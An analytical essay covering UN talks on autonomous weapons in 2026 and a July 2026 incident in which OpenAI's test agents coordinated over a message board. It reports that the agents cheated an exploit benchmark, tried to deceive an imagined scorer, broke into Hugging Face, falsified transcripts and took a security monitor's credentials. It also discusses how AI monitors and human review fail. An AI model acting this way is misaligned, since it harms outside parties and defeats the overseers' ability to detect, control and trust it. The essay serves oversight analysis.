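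That draft sets no numerical limits. The order for the 200 munitions specifies a target type, an area, a duration and, if each munition can strike only once, a maximum of 200 engagements. A swarm under such an order could search the square, choose among the armoured vehicles, divide them among its members and attack without further approval. An order for 2,000 munitions to search a whole district for a day could also comply, if the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. The draft restricts orders mainly through that condition, and limits on target type, area, duration and number of engagements are ways to meet it.

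If the limit on engagements applied separately to each munition in a swarm, a commander could double the total by launching twice as many. The draft refers to the scale of the operation, so it is more natural to count all the strikes together. But munitions can't keep a shared count if they can't communicate, so a commander who wanted no more than 60 strikes would have to launch only 60. With a swarm that communicates, the commander could launch 200 and have them stop after 60 strikes until somebody renewed the order, though jamming might make the count unreliable.

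These limits come from a draft. Accounts of the later negotiations do not list them among the deletions, but this is only weak evidence that the group kept them in the text it adopted on 4 September 2026.

In 2025 the chair had also asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target" (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). Just before the group adopted its text, Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had authorised in advance, without requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. This statement appears in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Other members have not necessarily accepted Türkiye's reading.

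In the same transcript, the chair explains that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The definition includes a weapon that itself selects which members of a class to attack, but excludes one that attacks a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that the attackers have identified. It therefore covers the 200 munitions, but would not if staff had identified one tank company and the munitions could attack only that company. The American directive draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

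### What changed on the last day

The July 2026 draft was stricter than the final text. It required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC regarded these requirements as a practical way to enforce the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

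The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays the report, the diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI. Human Rights Watch said the final text also no longer mentioned explainability, traceability, or the design and development of the weapons. The American, Russian and UN offices that the newspaper contacted did not respond.

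The group still agreed that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and it kept restrictions on weapons that cannot operate within the law. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. His remarks are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

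A general duty to understand the effects may still lead to some of the same precautions as a reliability requirement, because a commander cannot estimate the harm from 200 unpredictable munitions. But an inspector could have checked compliance with a reliability requirement using records of how often the munitions hit the wrong target. Disputes over whether a commander understood the likely effects are much harder to settle.

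### Arguments for and against binding rules

The American delegation objected to the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegations regularly argue that existing law already requires human judgement, that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies that ignored them, and that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's development and use. The United States also holds that no single standard can suit every weapon and mission.

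The objection to a single standard is sound if the standard is a fixed number, because a gun on a ship and 200 munitions over farmland should not have the same time limit. But a rule can require a commander to set separate limits for each operation, as the December draft did. The worry about enemies is harder to answer. A treaty would restrict them if they joined and complied, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for human approval, because the only difference may be a software setting.

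Accountability is also less certain than the American argument suggests. Another United Nations transcript records that one delegation wanted to keep the words "human control" because they help establish who is legally responsible if a weapon violates the law. If the munitions hit a bus, the commander may have relied on test results, the testers may never have seen that kind of bus, and the designers may have met every specification. The state can still be responsible, but a court may find that no individual committed a crime. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch told Reuters that supporters of new rules see such gaps because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

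Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It argued that existing law applies fully and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. Under that approach, one state could require approval for every strike while another required only a single order for thousands of strikes, and both could claim to keep humans in control.

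Israel also opposed binding rules at the November conference. In earlier rounds it had argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomy could make attacks more precise. This possible gain in precision is an argument for well-tested weapons, but it is not in itself a reason to oppose limits on area or time.

Austria, which wants a treaty, told the September meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid conflicting national interpretations. It was disappointed by the late changes to the expert group's text but considered the remaining elements a solid basis for negotiations. It said another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaigners, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft, including 66 members of the CCW.

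The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to add two rules to that draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces and armed groups might acquire them. The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time a munition reaches it.

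The 200 munitions could comply with both rules if they can tell combat vehicles from armoured ambulances. They would be illegal if the commander set them to find infantry. The proposed rules would therefore remove some of the hardest judgments about individual people, but they would not settle how many strikes one order may cover or how much harm to nearby civilians is excessive.

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. In their joint statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2026), they argued that states should act before armed forces start using these weapons routinely. They feared unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. They also blamed years of stalemate on states that had used the CCW's consensus rule to block progress.

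### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and its members have supported action by large majorities. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. When it voted again in December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the resolution, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In 2025 the United States and Israel also voted against.

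In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and a state that votes for an instrument does not necessarily support a binding treaty. Anews reported that Stop Killer Robots counted just over 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the November conference.

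### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

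Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately delayed the talks, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept. RBC-Ukraine, relaying The Guardian's report, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Ukraine and Iran were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to. Countries with advanced weapons were therefore on both sides of the division.

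Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The group will continue to work by consensus, so any member can still block a text.

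Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, stressed that its members had agreed to draw up an instrument after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

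Thöni's point is fair, since the group's earlier task had been only to formulate elements. But the mandate does not oblige the United States or Russia to accept anything they rejected in September. Supporters of stricter rules will have to either persuade both countries to restore words such as "predictable" and "reliable" or accept an instrument that omits them.

States that want a treaty could instead negotiate through the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots had identified before the conference as a possible forum. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have agreed treaties in 15 months. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither, and would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. Countries that joined could still agree on limits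 to how much one order may authorise, and refuse to build or buy weapons that cannot keep within those limits.

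## Hundreds of AI agents and few supervisors: the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task by issuing commands to a computer. Nobody had ordered the attack, and OpenAI discovered only nine days after the break-in that its own agents were probably responsible. The incident shows what can happen when a few people supervise many machines that start to coordinate, even though these agents were not weapons.

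### What the agents did

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

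The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. It ran them without its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and some tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal server.

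METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. That is about one every six seconds for five days, the same pace that the imagined supervisor of 100 drones faced. The messages were also hard to understand out of context. OpenAI's account does not suggest that anyone was reading them at the time.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their logs and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly, so they began large joint projects to deceive it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew quickly after agents found login credentials that other people had exposed online, and on 11 July agents broke into the company's servers. They later copied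 private data and code.

The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up any check of the logs, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

### What people at OpenAI saw

The table sets the agents' activity beside what OpenAI's staff knew, according to OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
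|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared server during training; some reached the internet | An internal team noticed both around 26 May |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
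| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led staff to ExploitGym, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

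Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned of its role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The clearest was the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's staff had far more information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They had traced the alert to the right test, knew about the message board and could have stopped the run, but they did not see how serious the activity was. After the server failed in July, they repaired the weakness the agents had used, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp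 the significance of the messages.

This judgment is easier to make in hindsight, as OpenAI notes. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents probably receives many strange alerts, and outsiders cannot tell how unreasonable the June decision was without knowing how many of those alerts were harmless. But knowledge of the notes was also scattered. One team saw them in May, on-call staff saw them in June, and the people who led the response in July did not understand what they meant.

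### Coordination that nobody ordered

OpenAI's agents organised themselves although OpenAI, unlike the designers of a drone swarm, intended them not to coordinate. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this one. The agents also adopted rules for shared resources, such as naming an owner and letting others call a halt or veto a plan.

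These rules sometimes worked well and sometimes hardly at all. One agent announced a high-stakes step, said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for replies. No reply came, so it proceeded. A person on the loop can also end up consenting by silence, which is not enough under the 1987 law on missile defence.

METR thinks the group achieved some results that no single agent of similar ability could have. METR also found conflicts between agents, and could not determine how much of their coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

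OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. It believes the habit spread from there to improvised channels, and it later found in a review that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply during one training run. Armed drones that have learned to cooperate over one radio link might also respond to one another through a shared map or target list that nobody regards as a channel.

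The agents also showed little sign of acting as the check that Amodei hopes soldiers provide by refusing unlawful orders. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent soon joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one experimental model, so their decisions were far from independent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells to the public, and the presence of this second model did not stop the attack.

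The agents' belief that a scorer read logs was also a common-cause failure. Agents took it from a published paper about the test and repeated it to newcomers, and hundreds of them then worked on a problem they did not have.

### Reviewing work that agents have finished

Most people who supervise AI agents do much more ordinary work, such as checking code. A programmer submits a change to a company's software as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it takes effect. This review is a form of human approval, and agents have greatly increased the number of requests.

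He, Agarwal and colleagues (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed. They roughly reached that target after ten months. By then the company's total number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

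Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation, the amount of close review grew much less than the number of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and commented on 39. A year later there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so the average reviewer commented on only about a tenth more pull requests than before. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

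A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read the code and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals do not capture every defect or show how hard the code will be to maintain. The study covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

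Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers also said that AI reviewers help them understand changes and decide which ones need attention. One company, StrongDM, instructs its agents that people must not review the code at all.

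When agents work faster, one person can end up supervising fewer of them, because there is more output to check. Suppose an agent works alone for an hour and its output takes 20 minutes to review. By the fan-out formula, one person can keep up with four such agents. If a new model writes three times as much in the hour, the review takes an hour and one person can keep up with only two. Human code review has already become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

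In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describing a stage of adoption in which hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception". Cherny says Anthropic is approaching this stage. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do this without understanding the result.

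Companies also count how often people step in while an agent is working. These counts are hard to interpret because a person may interrupt after understanding the code or because the program crashed. Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to understand the code. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors. Hawley saw a similar loss of skill in Patriot crews.

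As a remedy, they propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team understood an important part, work on it would stop until somebody did. Auditors could sample a small share of the work, so the method would still be practical with thousands of agents. But an audit comes after the agents have acted. Before a swarm enters service, an audit could show that an officer does not understand its software, but it could not help that officer stop an attack.

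### Pausing, recording and undoing

OpenAI could have paused its test on 27 June and accepted some delay. Stopping a missile defence during an attack may lead to deaths, so its operators have a much stronger reason to let a doubtful system continue. Software companies can therefore follow a stricter rule than armies can, and OpenAI has now adopted one. When a serious alert arrives, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

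OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any concerning activity that its monitors find, so a pause might come an hour after the first sign. On 11 July, agents first extracted information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC, posted credentials from it on the message board at 05:04 and first ran their own commands on the company's servers at 16:07. If the first alert had come at 04:38, a pause an hour later would have been too late to stop the agents posting the credentials, but would have come more than ten hours before they ran those commands. An hour would be too long to stop an attack by small drones with 20-minute batteries.

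A pause works only if people know everything that is running. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 29 July they found and shut down another version.

Software also leaves better records than most battles do. Investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, which let them reconstruct which agents proposed what and why others agreed. OpenAI could rerun safeguards on some of these records to see what the safeguards would have caught. But the records were incomplete, and METR found that agents had deliberately falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. The falsifications it found were obvious tests, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. Oktenli's warning that swarm records can be consistent and still wrong applies here too.

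Mistakes in code are often reversible. A developer can withdraw a faulty change, and OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The damage was harder to undo once it reached another company. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nobody could reverse the disclosure of its private code. In this respect, an agent with access to outside systems is more like a weapon than an agent that only proposes changes for review.

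Engineers can also test AI agents thousands of times, which Parnas thought impossible for a missile defence. Repetition helps only if the tests reward the right behaviour. OpenAI found that training had rewarded its experimental model for reaching its goals in unintended ways, and that the model probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on. A swarm could learn unwanted behaviour in the same way if its exercises were scored on hits, regardless of how the drones achieved them.

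### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Other AI systems might monitor agents when people can't read everything the agents do. OpenAI is extending this monitoring to all work in which a model can use tools. The monitors examine an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alert staff to signs of deception or attempts to bypass security. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

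OpenAI's coding product has a similar feature called auto-review. When an agent requests an action that needs special permission, a second model checks the request and either blocks it or refers it to the user. People therefore have fewer requests to approve and can spend longer on each. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

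These results are encouraging, but they come from the company, which tested the monitors on an incident it already understood. The agents also made monitoring easier by writing openly about what they were doing. They tried to mislead the scorer they imagined but did little to hide their reasoning. A monitor that depends on such openness would be much less useful against agents that kept their plans out of the text, or with drone software that does not write out its reasoning.

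Earlier detection would not have been enough by itself either, because a security tool had already detected the June activity and people had decided to let it continue. The new rule on pausing addresses that problem more directly than better monitors do, but it could be hard to sustain if there are many false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 agents and wrongly flags one harmless agent in 200 (invented figures). Investigating the 100 false alarms at 30 minutes each would take staff 50 hours. They would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss its alerts more quickly.

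A deeper objection is that the monitor and the agents it watches may fail together. METR's investigation is some evidence for this. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). If each had only a million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

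Those copies made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and had given the change an innocent-sounding description. The copy that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second copy to check the first, and it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh because other agents had approved the change.

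METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The evidence is therefore stronger for shared blind spots than for deliberate collusion. METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. An unreliable monitor can still be better than none, as long as people do not treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

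Using another company's model as the monitor might reduce the shared blind spots, though two companies' models can learn the same errors from similar training data. Alarms that don't interpret text are more independent. The alerts that reached OpenAI's staff in June and July came from network activity, a failed server and unusual requests for access. An agent's explanation for such activity, however convincing, does not switch off the alarm.

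Those alarms themselves need protection from the machines they monitor. On 19 July, the day of the alert that finally exposed the attack, agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
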